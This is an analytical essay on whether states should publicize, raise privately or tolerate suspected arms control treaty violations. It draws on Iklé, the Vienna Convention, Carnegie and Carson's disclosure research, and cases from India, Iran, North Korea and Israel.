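# Whether to Publicize, Privately Raise or Quietly Tolerate a Suspected Treaty Violation

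## What can a state do when it suspects a treaty partner of cheating?

Arms control agreements limit the weapons that states may build, test or deploy, and the governments that sign them watch one another for signs of cheating. When one government's intelligence services find such a sign, that government (the detecting state) can publicly accuse the other (the suspected state), raise the matter in private, or say nothing. Governments have mostly faced this choice over nuclear weapons and missiles. They would also face it under an agreement to limit the training of AI systems, though none exists yet.

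Officials recommending one of these courses rarely have a clear case. Satellite pictures may show a half-finished building that could serve a permitted purpose or a forbidden one, and the treaty may be vague on the point in dispute. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, describe compliance assessments as almost always a matter of judgment and trace many early American–Soviet disputes to loose treaty language. The treaty may also be worth keeping, since a state that breaks one rule may still be observing the rest. Officials therefore have considerable latitude. According to Patton and Podvig (2025), in *Verification Without a Treaty*, the same facts can produce an accusation or a quiet consultation, "depending on the politics of the moment".

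Much of the evidence comes from what treaties call national technical means: a state's own tools for watching another state from a distance, such as satellites, aircraft and stations that intercept signals. UNIDIR's *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, adds that the phrase is also a euphemism for everything a state's intelligence organizations know, however they learned it, and that negotiators have tended to avoid defining it. Some treaties permit these tools and forbid each party to interfere with the other's, but only so far as their use accords with international law, wording meant to exclude espionage. A government whose best evidence came from a spy therefore holds something that the treaty does not recognize. (The phrase is fading from American military usage. FAS, the Federation of American Scientists, noticed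 that the Defense Department dropped the abbreviation from its dictionary in June 2019.)

### Iklé's question

Around 1960, the debate on arms control focused on how to detect cheating. In *After Detection*, a *Foreign Affairs* article, the American strategist Fred Iklé (1961) asked what would happen next. He argued that detection is worth little by itself, because a government tempted to cheat considers what would happen after it was caught. *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”* (Roberts, 2001) quotes his central claim that a high chance of detection will not deter a state that thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

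In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), a memorandum for the research organization RAND, Iklé divides the possible consequences of a violation into four kinds. World opinion may turn against the violator. The injured country may react politically. It may take military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without an agreement, or it may take measures that go further. Iklé expected little from world opinion, because people soon forget, and thought economic and political sanctions would be hard to sustain. That left the military measures, where the distinction between restoring the situation and punishing the violator matters most.

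Some simple algebra, which is not Iklé's, shows why. Suppose a state would gain G from undetected cheating, and the chance of detection is p. If the injured state only restores the old balance, the cheat expects to gain (1 − p)G, which is positive whenever p is below 1. Iklé described the cheat's position as "heads you lose, tails we're even". If detection also brings a penalty L, the cheat expects (1 − p)G − pL, which is negative only when L is larger than G(1 − p)/p. The penalty must therefore exceed the whole gain when the chance of detection is 50%, but only a ninth of the gain when it is 90%. Because deterrence depends on the loss the cheat expects, doubt about whether the injured state will act weakens it just as a mild penalty would.

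This argument favors a public response, though it does not strictly require one. A government can threaten or punish the suspected state in private, and that state will feel it. But other states that the rule binds or concerns learn nothing from a penalty they never hear about. Iklé's punishments also burden the state that imposes them, which must accept higher defense spending and the risk of a sharper military competition. An elected government probably could not keep getting that money from its legislature for long without explaining why it was needed.

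### The steps between silence and accusation

The National Institute for Public Policy, an American research institute, drew up a list of questions for studying past treaty violations. The possible responses it lists include inaction, accommodation, a renegotiated agreement, diplomatic pressure, a retaliatory breach, economic sanctions and military action (NIPP, 2021). Whom to tell about a suspected violation is a separate decision, and a state's options go well beyond publicizing it, raising it privately or quietly tolerating it.

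| Step | Who learns of the suspicion | What the detecting state can still undo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Silence | Nobody outside its own government | Nearly everything, while the secret holds |
| Private demarche (a formal, usually confidential approach to another government) | The suspected state's leaders | It can drop the matter, but they now know that someone is watching |
| Treaty commission | The delegations and their governments | It can accept an explanation and close the question |
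| Confidential briefing of allies | Allied governments | It can revise its assessment, but every new reader adds a risk of a leak |
| Confidential report to an international body | The body's officials, perhaps its governing board | It may lose control of what follows, such as an inspection |
| Authorized leak | The public, with no official on record | It can decline to confirm the story |
| Public compliance finding (an official judgment that a state has or has not kept an agreement) | Everyone | It can change the finding later, at some cost to its credibility |
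| Declaration of material breach | Everyone, with legal consequences | It can revoke a legal notice, but not the accusation |

The order is rough, since a briefing of six allies may be more likely to reach the newspapers than a report to a discreet international official. Governments also often take several steps at once.

A state can raise its suspicion in a treaty commission. The United States and the Soviet Union created the Standing Consultative Commission through their 1972 agreements, and later treaties set up successors under other names. UNIDIR explains that such bodies meet away from the press and public so that delegates can speak frankly. They have no power over either side. The Standing Consultative Commission, for example, could not impose sanctions, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017). Roberts quotes an American secretary of defense who called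 it "a diplomatic carpet under which Soviet violations have been continuously swept". Podvig and Woolf credit the commissions with resolving numerous technical problems, and think they work best when both governments want to avoid a political dispute. These views are compatible, because a commission without enforcement power can settle only the issues that both sides want settled.

Treaties with many members often have an international organization to receive complaints, and UNIDIR describes how it can escalate them. Officials of the organization take up minor infringements directly with the state concerned. More serious questions go to the head of the organization or its executive body, then perhaps to an inspection, a conference of all the members and, as a last resort, the United Nations General Assembly or Security Council. Starting at the lowest level is meant to keep small breaches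 and mistaken suspicions from growing into political crises that damage the treaty. A state that suspects a violation can also give the organization its own intelligence. The United States gave satellite photographs to the United Nations commission that was disarming Iraq in the 1990s, and let it use a U-2 reconnaissance aircraft. Such help may make the organization look like the instrument of one member, and may reveal how much that member's satellites can see.

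A state can make its accusation public and official by issuing a compliance finding, which puts the charge on the record without committing the government to leave the treaty. The US State Department reports to Congress every year on how well the United States and other countries are keeping their arms control commitments. In April 2020 it sent Congress an unclassified summary of that year's report and released the summary to the public, according to New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance* (2020).

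A state can declare a material breach, a term defined in the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the 1969 agreement that sets out how treaties begin, operate and end. Under Article 60, a breach is material if a state repudiates the treaty in a way the convention does not allow, or violates a provision "essential to the accomplishment of the object or purpose of the treaty". As worded, the second test depends more on the importance of the provision than on the size of the violation.

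If one party to a two-state treaty commits a material breach, the other may end the treaty or suspend all or part of it. If the treaty has more than two members, the others can end it only if they all agree. A member specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the offender. Any member may suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes every party's position. That condition naturally fits a case in which one state secretly rearms while the others disarm.

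### What a state can and cannot take back

A government that stays silent can still publish its evidence later, but it cannot take the evidence back once it is public. If the evidence turns out to be wrong, a correction will not restore the suspected state's trust or the usefulness of a sensor that the state has since learned to evade. This is a real argument for starting with the quieter steps when the evidence is weak and likely to improve.

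Under the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a state that wants to suspend or end a treaty must notify the other parties in writing, state its reasons and, except in cases of special urgency, wait at least three months for objections. It may revoke the notice at any time before it takes effect. A government can therefore use the notice as a final warning and withdraw it if the suspected state gives way, although withdrawing it does not undo the accusation politically.

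Staying silent can make it harder for a state to act on a violation later. Under Article 45 of the convention, a state loses the right to invoke a breach if it knows the facts and its conduct amounts to accepting that the treaty remains in force. A few months of checking the evidence would hardly count as acceptance, but years of business as usual might. A private protest on the record is probably the simplest protection. Delay also has a practical risk, because a warning is useful only while there is still time to act on it. Carnegie and Carson (2018), in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, a study of when governments reveal other states' violations and when they hide them, point out that a government that hides one risks criticism at home and abroad if the decision becomes known. It would then have to explain its own silence as well as the violation.

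### What the choice is for

Much of the disagreement over publicity is about what the detecting state wants. If it mainly wants the breach to end, it has reason to leave the suspected state a way to back down, since a government can more easily stop a forbidden project if it has not publicly denied that the project exists. If it wants to preserve the treaty, the best choice is less clear. Quiet handling keeps the treaty's opponents from using a minor breach against it. But a serious breach that goes unanswered and later becomes public may discredit the treaty more than an early accusation would have.

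Allies within range of a forbidden missile need to know about it, and a confidential briefing may be enough to warn them. But a warning to every member of a large treaty will not stay confidential for long.

Preparing a military response takes time and money. American negotiators came to judge verification by whether it would reveal a militarily significant violation early enough for the United States to offset it. Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to President Reagan, defended the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles to the Senate in roughly these terms. A violation that is not militarily significant needs no military response, though Podvig and Woolf expect that both countries would still have demanded an explanation. A state would publicize such a violation for political reasons, to show that the rule matters or to cast doubt on the violator's other promises.

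The wish to protect sources and methods, the people, sensors and techniques that produced the intelligence, weighs against all of these. The more evidence a government reveals to persuade others, the more the suspected state learns about how to hide. Patton and Podvig observe that compliance disputes can become harder to resolve when the accuser will not disclose the basis for its charge. A state may thus damage its diplomatic relations by making an accusation, yet convince nobody because it has protected its source.

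### Three cases

The United States responded differently in three cases from the past half century. In the early 1980s it found the Soviet Union building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow one. It complained first in the treaty commission and then in public, and the Soviet Union eventually admitted the violation. From 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the treaty on intermediate-range missiles with a ground-launched cruise missile called the 9M729. Russia was still denying the charge in January 2019, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), and the two governments never resolved the dispute. Through much of the 1980s, American officials knew a great deal about Pakistan's work on a nuclear bomb but said little about it in public.

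Pakistan's case is legally different from the other two. Pakistan had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement under which most states renounce nuclear weapons, so it could not violate that treaty. It did break assurances it had given to Washington and cross thresholds that American law had set for countries receiving American aid. Carnegie and Carson still count programs like Pakistan's as violations, arguing that governments had come to treat the rule against new nuclear arsenals as binding on everyone. That is reasonable for studying why a government hides what it knows. But because Pakistan was outside the treaty, the United States had no treaty commission in which to raise the matter and no treaty with Pakistan whose material breach it could declare. The legal pressure was instead on the American government, because its own laws could require it to cut off aid if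 it admitted what it knew.

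## What does an accusation cost in intelligence sources?

A government that reveals enough evidence to convince others may lose the source it came from, and then miss the next violation.

### How evidence betrays its origin

Suppose 40 officials know about a forbidden missile test, and six of them attended the meeting that approved it. If the detecting state says only that the test took place, the suspected state has to consider all 40 as possible sources, along with every foreign radar and satellite that might have observed the test. If the detecting state quotes a remark from the meeting, the suspected state can narrow its search to those six people and the meeting room. Because so few people could have supplied the quotation, it persuades outsiders but also endangers the source.

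Photographs also reveal a lot about the satellites that took them. A sharp image shows how small an object the camera can resolve, and the shadows indicate the time of day. Because satellites follow predictable orbits, the time may be enough to identify the satellite and calculate when it will next pass overhead.

After an accusation, the suspected state adapts. *Secrets in Global Governance*, Carnegie and Carson's book on how international organizations handle sensitive information, describes what happens to each kind of source. People who learn that someone has intercepted their calls switch to another channel. A spy may face expulsion, prison or death. The owner of a photographed site can move or cover it.

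One historical example is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy published photographs that American U-2 aircraft had taken of Soviet missiles in Cuba. The photographs won him support at home and helped to unite other governments against the Soviet Union. But according to a CIA memorandum of March 1963, American intelligence had revealed so much about its workings that "the Soviets will know exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future". The agency's director reported in another memorandum that month that the disclosures had impaired American intelligence collection. Intelligence agencies have a professional interest in finding that disclosure does harm, so these assessments are weaker evidence than a record of something the Soviet Union later managed to hide.

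During the wars in the former Yugoslavia, Germany released drone photographs that showed evidence of mass graves. According to an account that Carnegie and Carson quote, this alerted Serb leaders, who had the graves destroyed and the remains scattered, so the publicity helped the perpetrators destroy proof of the crime.

Other countries can learn from an accusation as well. If a government publishes satellite photographs of one state's hidden nuclear site, a second state may decide to build its own site underground. The detecting state could thus lose its view of a country it never accused. (Publicity may also lead third states to break the rule themselves, which is a separate cost.)

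Publicizing a suspected violation sometimes does little damage to intelligence sources. The suspected state may know that a satellite is watching but lack the money to move its program underground. It may already have discovered the source, or the information may be too old to help it.

### India, 1995 and 1998

A government can also lose sources by showing its evidence privately. In late 1995 American analysts saw in satellite images that India was preparing for a nuclear test at Pokhran. India had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and would have broken no treaty by testing underground, but Washington feared an arms race between India and Pakistan. Clark (2021), writing in a journal for former intelligence officers, recounts that the American ambassador, Frank Wisner, formally demanded that India stop. When Indian officials asked why the United States expected a test, Wisner showed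 them satellite images of vehicles and test equipment being moved around the site. India then suspended the preparations.

American intelligence gave no warning of India's nuclear tests on 11 and 13 May 1998. The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, concludes that India had learned from the 1995 episode and earlier ones, and that it hid preparations for the 1998 tests through deception and much better concealment at Pokhran.

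The connection is plausible, but the demarche was not the only disclosure. On 15 December 1995 the *New York Times* reported, citing American intelligence officials, that satellites had photographed suspicious activity at Pokhran. According to Live History India's *India's Nuclear Journey*, the story appeared while Wisner was still traveling. India would therefore have learned that satellites were watching the site even if Wisner had not shown his pictures. The pictures probably also revealed which movements had given the preparations away.

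Despite India's concealment, satellites took images in 1998 that could have provided early warning of its nuclear tests, but nobody analyzed them in time, according to the National Security Archive. After the tests, a commission led by retired admiral David Jeremiah reviewed the intelligence agencies' performance and recommended improvements. In *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests*, a report for Congress, Best (1998) argues that the new Indian government's commitment to "inducting" nuclear weapons should have made analysts much more alert to signs of a test. Best also says that analysts persistently tend to discount moves by other countries that seem irrational.

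In another collection of documents, the National Security Archive suggests that India's retreat under American pressure in 1995 may have influenced what analysts expected in 1998. If so, the demarche's success contributed to the failure through its effect on analysts in Washington, as well as through its effects at Pokhran.

Wisner's disclosure probably made the 1998 preparations harder to see, but investigators have not shown that the United States would have detected them without it. The disclosure may also have delayed testing. India did not test for almost two and a half years afterward, although it might have held off anyway. The State Department's *Additional Testimony and Q's and A's for Congressional Briefing* (1995), prepared just after the demarche, records that American officials did not think Prime Minister Rao had decided to test.

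### The disclosure dilemma

Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, develop a theory of this problem and test it on nuclear intelligence. They call what a state gains by exposing a violation the incrimination benefit, and what it loses when others change their behavior the adaptation cost. A dilemma exists only if both are substantial. A government that wants to protect a guilty ally gains nothing from exposure and stays silent, while one whose evidence would not help anyone hide can publish it. Carnegie and Carson expect most governments that face the dilemma to withhold what they know.

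Sharing intelligence only with close allies is rarely enough. A government that wants the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programs, to act against a suspected state needs votes on the agency's Board of Governors. In Carnegie and Carson's example, the United States might trust Britain and Australia with raw intelligence but need the support of Ghana and Estonia.

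One proposed way to accuse a state without exposing intelligence sources is to work through an international organization that can keep secrets. The detecting state gives its intelligence to a few officials there, who check it against other information and announce a conclusion without revealing the sensitive details. The organization needs secure storage and a reputation for unbiased technical judgment. Its secrecy can be imperfect, as long as it reduces the expected harm from disclosure below the benefit.

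Let B be the benefit of publishing and A the harm from losing the source, so that publication is worth B − A. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that giving the intelligence to a confidential body delivers half the benefit, because the body is slow and may reject the evidence, and carries a one in five chance of a leak that exposes the source. This option is then worth 0.5B − 0.2A, which is better than silence if A is below 2.5B and better than publication if A is above about 0.6B. Without the body, the government would stay silent whenever A was greater than B. The body therefore receives some intelligence that would otherwise have remained secret (when A is between B and 2.5B) and some that the government would otherwise have published (when A is between about 0.6B and B).

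To test the theory, Carnegie and Carson collected new data on intelligence that governments had disclosed to the IAEA and analyzed what they describe as all nuclear proliferation cases. They compared the periods before and after the agency strengthened its protection of secrets. The change followed the 1991 Gulf War, which exposed a large Iraqi weapons program that the agency's inspectors had missed. According to *Briefly Noted* (2021), a review of *Secrets in Global Governance* in *Ethics & International Affairs*, the agency had previously mainly verified what states declared about themselves. In the early 1990s it began to accept intelligence from members about other members. Carnegie and Carson found that better protection led governments to share more intelligence and reduced the number of suspected nuclear facilities.

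I would trust the first of these findings more than the second.

Governments keep most such disclosures secret, so any count is incomplete, but one would expect sharing to rise once the agency began to accept intelligence. The number of suspected facilities is harder to interpret, because it can fall when states close facilities or when they hide them better, as India did at Pokhran.

The sample is also small. Carnegie and Carson's book has case studies of 14 countries, and by the dates given, only six continue past 1991: Iran, Israel, Libya, North Korea, Pakistan and Syria. The agency's reforms coincided with the end of the Cold War, which Carnegie and Carson discuss as a rival explanation. They also compare American allies with other countries, since their theory predicts that better protection will mainly bring out intelligence about rivals. This comparison helps because a general easing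 of tensions should have made sharing easier in every case. But the end of the Cold War also changed which countries American officials wanted to expose, and the agency was becoming more interested in hidden facilities at the same time.

### Ways to reveal less

A government can remove the sensitive details and publish the rest, a practice intelligence officials call scrubbing. Carnegie and Carson argue that inspectors or peacekeepers who receive only a conclusion cannot check it or follow it up. They add that other governments, knowing the accuser has a stake in the matter, may suspect it of manipulating them.

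Good Authority's *The Trump administration is revealing U.S. intelligence operations*, an article by the same two scholars, gives examples from 2019. When American officials accused Russia of secret nuclear tests without releasing any evidence, Russia called the charge groundless. In the same period the United States blamed Iran for attacks on oil tankers and released a surveillance video that appeared to show an Iranian crew removing an unexploded mine from one of the ships. Even some allies doubted that interpretation. So a government can give up some of its secrecy and still fail to persuade. (Over the 9M729 missile, American officials released details in stages.)

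Giving the evidence to a confidential body preserves more of its value, especially if the body has inspectors. They can use a secret tip to decide where to look, and the body can openly show whatever evidence they find. But officials may have to show the original intelligence to a wider group to get permission to inspect.

The IAEA's analysis of samples from North Korea's Yongbyon nuclear complex contradicted the country's account of how much plutonium it had separated. The agency wanted to examine two suspected nuclear waste sites, which could have settled the question. In a closed meeting in February 1993, it showed its board American satellite images indicating that North Korea had tried to disguise one of the sites. The board called on North Korea to let inspectors in. North Korea refused, and in March announced that it would withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

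The images helped persuade the board, but not North Korea. They also showed the governments in the room, including China's, what American satellites could see. This audience was much smaller than a newspaper's, but much larger than the handful of officials in Carnegie and Carson's model. The agency's own samples mattered because they meant the board did not have to rely on American intelligence alone.

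A third option is to wait until an accusation would do little further damage to the source. American officials said they had followed the construction of Iran's underground enrichment plant at Fordow, near Qom, for several years before speaking about it publicly. By September 2009, they said, Iran had learned that the plant was no longer secret. Iran wrote to the IAEA on 21 September to say that it was building another enrichment plant. Four days later, the leaders of the United States, Britain and France publicly accused it of concealing the site.

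Waiting gave the three governments time to check their evidence, and they still exposed the plant before it began operating. But construction continued meanwhile, and Iran's letter largely determined when they had to speak. The long silence also had a diplomatic drawback. Hibbs (2012) reports in *Intel Inside* that the disclosure took Russia by surprise, at a time when Western governments wanted Russian support against Iran. Exposure ended the plant's usefulness as a secret site but did not close it. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* records that Iran was still enriching uranium at Fordow before the Israeli and American attacks of June 2025.

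Finally, the detecting state can look for a second source that it is willing to reveal. If a spy reports a hidden building, a commercial satellite may be able to photograph it. Finding a second source can take time, and for some secrets, such as a conversation or an order, none may exist. The second source may also fail to protect the first. A suspected state that sees foreigners photographing one unmarked building in an empty valley will wonder who told them where to look. The first source is best protected when the foreigners had another reason to be watching.

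### Dangers for the body that receives the intelligence

International inspectors need help from national intelligence agencies. *Secrets in Global Governance* argues that governments will not let an international organization spy for itself, since it might use those powers against them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than through its own work. But no nuclear arms control treaty requires those agencies to share what they know, and *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes this sharing as voluntary, informal and inconsistent.

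Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, sees national intelligence agencies and international inspectorates as complementary. The agencies are better at finding the first signs of secret activity, while inspectors have the legitimacy to visit a site and confirm or disprove the allegation. Acton considers sharing information critical to effective verification but warns that it creates risks for both sides.

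A supplier may manipulate the receiving body with false or misleading evidence. Hibbs explains that countries usually degrade photographs before supplying them, to protect their methods, which makes the photographs harder to authenticate. The most carefully protected intelligence may therefore be the hardest to check. In 2003, however, the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, concluded that intelligence alleging renewed nuclear work in Iraq was not genuine. The United States and its allies invaded anyway, but the agency had shown that it would not automatically endorse intelligence from a powerful member.

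A state can manipulate an international agency with accurate intelligence by sharing what it knows about its rivals and withholding what it knows about its friends. The agency will usually not know what it is missing. *Briefly Noted* reports that the United States shares more intelligence with the IAEA than any other country does, and that this has led the agency to scrutinize Iran more closely than Pakistan. Some of that difference must be due to Iran's membership in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Pakistan has not joined. But an agency that depends on one main supplier of intelligence will tend to focus on the states that supplier chooses to report on.

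The supplier can also go to the press. In late 2012 the Associated Press published a graph, apparently from Iran, with calculations of the explosive yield of a nuclear weapon. The AP said officials from a country critical of Iran's program had leaked the document to strengthen the case for stopping that program. Hibbs thought the IAEA had probably already seen the graph, and that its staff had debated whether it was genuine. The leak made the document public while its meaning was still in dispute, and the agency's director general, Yukiya Amano, refused to say whether the agency knew of it.

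Such episodes make it harder for the agency to keep the trust of its other members. Russian diplomats began to describe its methods as "intelligence-driven", and Iran's ambassador accused Western countries of using the agency to intrude on the national security of weaker states. Both governments had their own interests to defend, but a state that has to answer a charge without seeing the evidence has a reasonable complaint. Jenkins's *IAEA Intelligence Acquisition Practices* cites two former IAEA officials, Tariq Rauf and Robert Kelley, who called the lack of a transparent process for handling such intelligence a structural weakness of the agency. A rule that the accused state must see the evidence would be fairer, but governments would probably then give the agency less intelligence.

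## When does publicity lead other states to break the rules?

Scholars of international relations have mostly assumed that exposing violations strengthens the rules. A state that keeps an agreement worries that its partners may be cheating, and may cheat first to protect itself. If it trusts somebody to expose cheating, it can keep complying with less risk. Exposure also helps governments organize a punishment and gives each of them a reputation to protect.

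In their 2018 article, Carnegie and Carson accept that exposure often works this way. But they argue that it can also lead other states to break the same rule, so a government that supports the rule may do best to hide another state's breach. They call this strategic obfuscation.

### Pessimism and threat

A state that learns of widespread cheating may conclude that other governments care less about the rule than it had thought, and that breaking it would do little harm to its own reputation. Carnegie and Carson call this the pessimism mechanism. They take the idea from sociologists such as Erving Goffman and Georg Simmel, who saw that hidden rule-breaking can help a rule survive. Later researchers, studying subjects from tax payment to juvenile gangs, found that when offenses are hard to see, people underestimate how often others break a rule, so more of them obey it.

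Pessimism about whether other states comply should do the most damage to a new rule that few states have accepted, and none where everyone already assumes that cheating is common. Carnegie and Carson also suggest that a single violation may matter more among states than among taxpayers, because there are so few states.

Under the threat mechanism, a state breaks the rule out of fear. If it learns that its enemy is building forbidden weapons, it may build its own, even if every other country is keeping the rule. Only a violation that endangers the state has this effect, so the mechanism matters for arms control and ceasefires but much less for human rights, where the victims are usually the violator's own citizens. Both mechanisms can produce reactive violations, which are breaches by other states that have learned of the first one.

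### The game

Carnegie and Carson turn the argument into a game with three players. A is a state that may break the rule, B is a third state that may do the same, and E is an enforcer (the detecting state) that wants both to comply. The game runs as follows:

1. Chance decides whether A would gain a lot or a little from breaking the rule. B knows only the odds.
2. A complies or breaks the rule. E sees what A does, but B does not.
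3. If A has broken the rule, chance decides how severely E can punish it. E then publicizes the breach or hides it.
4. If E publicizes the breach, A can return to compliance and escape punishment, or persist and suffer it. B sees which A chooses.
5. B complies or breaks the rule. If E hid the breach, B knows only that nobody has announced one.

All three players value compliance, and A and B also gain something from having the forbidden weapons. Write ω for the value B places on each state that complies, b for B's net benefit from its own weapons, and d for the extra security B gets from matching an armed A. B's payoffs are then:

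| | A complies | A breaks the rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| B complies | 2ω | ω |
| B breaks the rule | ω + b | b + d |

When ω lies between b and b + d, B does best by copying A. Outside that range, B does the same thing whatever A does, so E has no reason to hide anything.

Suppose B does not know whether A has secretly broken the rule, and puts the chance at x. B then expects to gain b + xd − ω by breaking the rule itself, so it will comply as long as x is below (ω − b)/d. With the made-up values ω = 4, b = 2 and d = 6, the threshold is one third, so B will comply if it thinks there is a 30% chance that A is cheating, but will arm if it knows that A is.

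E gets θ for each state that complies, and loses a small amount s if it hides a breach. If publicity brings A back into compliance, E gets 2θ. If publicity fails and B copies A, E gets nothing. If E hides the breach and B stays compliant, E gets θ − s. E therefore publicizes a breach unless A would persist after exposure and B would copy A if it knew about the breach but comply if it did not.

Carnegie and Carson present this result as covering both mechanisms, threat and pessimism, but their algebra includes only the threat. They assume that each state's compliance is worth the same to B however many others comply. B therefore gives up the same amount, ω, by breaking the rule whether or not A has broken it, and A's conduct affects B's decision only through d. They acknowledge in their online appendix that this assumption removes any effect of the overall rate of cheating on a state's willingness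 to comply. Evidence for the pessimism mechanism therefore has to come from historical documents.

Hiding a breach also works only if B is unsure what A has done. In a version of the game in the appendix, B knows how much A would gain and how hard E can punish A, so B can work out what A has done. Hiding a breach then achieves nothing, and E publicizes every one.

In Carnegie and Carson's game, E is never wrong about A and loses nothing by showing its evidence. Real officials may have only a photograph of an ambiguous building, and a mistaken accusation could lead B to arm against a weapon that does not exist. Suppose E also loses intelligence sources worth c when it publicizes. If A will persist and B will comply whatever E does, E gets θ − c from publicity and θ − s from silence, where s is the small loss from hiding the breach. E then prefers silence whenever c is greater than s, whereas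 in the original game it would publicize. So the game probably overstates how often publicity is the better choice.

### Thirteen nuclear programs

Carnegie and Carson tested their prediction on how the United States handled other countries' secret nuclear weapons programs after about 1967, when a general norm against new arsenals was taking hold. They left out Iran because its case was still open, Yugoslavia because key American documents remain classified, and Syria because the United States knew no more than other countries did. That left 13 programs in 12 countries, with Iraq counted twice.

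For each program, they used declassified American documents, supplemented by histories, to judge whether officials expected the country to give in to pressure and whether officials expected other states to follow its example. They rated the regional threat as high if officials thought more than one other state would respond by acquiring its own nuclear weapons or hosting another power's. They rated the norm as most fragile from 1968 to 1978, less fragile from 1979 to 1990, and least fragile after that. They rated the overall risk as high if either the regional threat or the norm's fragility was high.

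| | Officials expected pressure to work | Officials expected pressure to fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High risk that others would follow | Publicized: North Korea, Iraq after 1990, South Korea, Taiwan | Hidden: Israel, India, Pakistan, Iraq before 1990, South Africa |
| Low risk that others would follow | Publicized: Algeria, Libya | Publicized: Argentina, Brazil |

All 13 programs fit the prediction. If Washington had picked five of them to hide at random, the chance of picking these five would have been 1 in 1,287, so luck is very unlikely to explain the fit. The coding is a bigger worry, because Carnegie and Carson used much the same documents to judge what officials expected and what those officials did. An official who wanted to leave a program alone for other reasons would have had a strong incentive to write that pressure would fail.

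Some cases are also less clear-cut than the table suggests. India openly exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and called it peaceful. The United States kept private its judgment that India would go on to build weapons, and the State Department told its embassy in New Delhi to keep a "low-key" tone with reporters. A 1985 intelligence review described the ambiguity as useful because other countries could "pretend nothing has happened". But Pakistan, the neighbor with the most to fear, did not ignore the test, which Carnegie and Carson themselves call a major reason for its nuclear program.

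The United States first publicized South Africa's nuclear program and later concealed it. In 1977 it joined France, West Germany and Britain in threatening to break off relations if South Africa tested a nuclear device, and then announced that it had stopped the test. It began concealing the program as Cold War rivalry revived and cooperation with the Soviet Union became harder. Carnegie and Carson classify the program as hidden.

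One rival explanation is that the United States shielded its friends and exposed its enemies. Carnegie and Carson reply that India and Iraq, which it shielded, were not American allies. South Korea and Taiwan also count against this explanation, because the United States exposed both even though they depended on its protection.

A looser version of this explanation fits the evidence better. The United States may have been quieter about countries from which it wanted something. In the 1980s it wanted more trade and closer relations with Iraq, and American officials did not propose exposing the Iraqi program until July 1990, as Iraqi troops were massing on Kuwait's border. Friendship also affected how publicly American officials raised suspected programs. They drew attention to the South Korean and Taiwanese programs mostly through anonymous leaks and quiet consultations, but denounced Iraq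 and North Korea openly.

Pakistan's case is poor evidence for the theory. Carnegie and Carson call it "overdetermined", because Washington needed Pakistani help in Afghanistan and would have had to cut off aid if it admitted what it knew about Pakistan's nuclear program. They answer in an appendix that American officials had decided to hide the program before the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. But they also write, in a note to the same appendix, that the United States did not try to hide it before 1980.

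Carnegie and Carson define publicity much more broadly than usual. They include confidential sharing with another government or an international organization, as well as official statements and authorized leaks. In 1989, for example, American officials told South Korean, Soviet and Chinese leaders about a suspicious building near North Korea's Yongbyon reactor, and the study treats this as part of a policy of publicity. Carnegie and Carson are therefore comparing telling some other government with telling none, so an official cannot use their results to choose between briefing allies quietly and holding a press conference. That choice should matter on their own theory, because a private briefing is enough to frighten one neighbor, but pessimism can spread only if many states hear the news.

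The documents show that American officials worried that one state's violation would prompt others. A 1975 CIA study recommended delaying further "nuclear debuts" so that they would not gather momentum. An intelligence assessment from the mid-1980s suggested that the norm might become harder to break the longer it went without an open violation.

The study does not test whether the officials were right. American analysts warned in 1986 that exposing North Korea's nuclear program could lead South Korea to develop nuclear weapons. The program did become public, and North Korea tested a device in 2006, but South Korea did not build a bomb, probably partly because of American protection. This is only one case, but it suggests that other states are less certain to respond with violations of their own than officials feared, at least if they have a strong ally.

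### Israel in 1969

Carnegie and Carson's main example of a hidden program is Israel's. By 1969 the United States had concluded that Israel possessed a nuclear weapon. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had been open for signature for only a year, and Cohen and Burr (2006) point out in *Israel crosses the threshold* that its ratification was still uncertain.

When Israel contracted to buy American Phantom aircraft in November 1968, it promised not to be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons into the region. American officials soon realized that Israel read this promise narrowly. According to a White House memorandum that Ynetnews quotes, the Israelis thought they could possess the weapons as long as they did not test, deploy or announce them.

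Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, wanted to pressure Israel over its nuclear program. Packard warned that failing to check the program would "involve us in a conspiracy with Israel", according to the National Security Archive. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, supported some of their ideas but doubted that the United States could stop the program. In *Memorandum from Henry Kissinger to President Nixon, 'Israeli Nuclear Program'* (1969), he recognized that it might have gone too far. He also thought Israel might sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because the treaty had enough loopholes for weapons research to continue.

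Kissinger therefore resorted to secrecy, writing that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". American officials feared that if Israel's arsenal became public, Arab governments would ask the Soviet Union for nuclear protection and eventually seek weapons of their own. The Soviet Union could more easily refuse such a request while the arsenal was only a rumor, and the American documents that Fox News quotes suggest that the Soviets might "have an incentive not to know". These arguments are about threat, but the documents also show pessimism. A State Department memorandum of February 1969 warned that a known Israeli capability would make other technically able countries less likely to sign the treaty.

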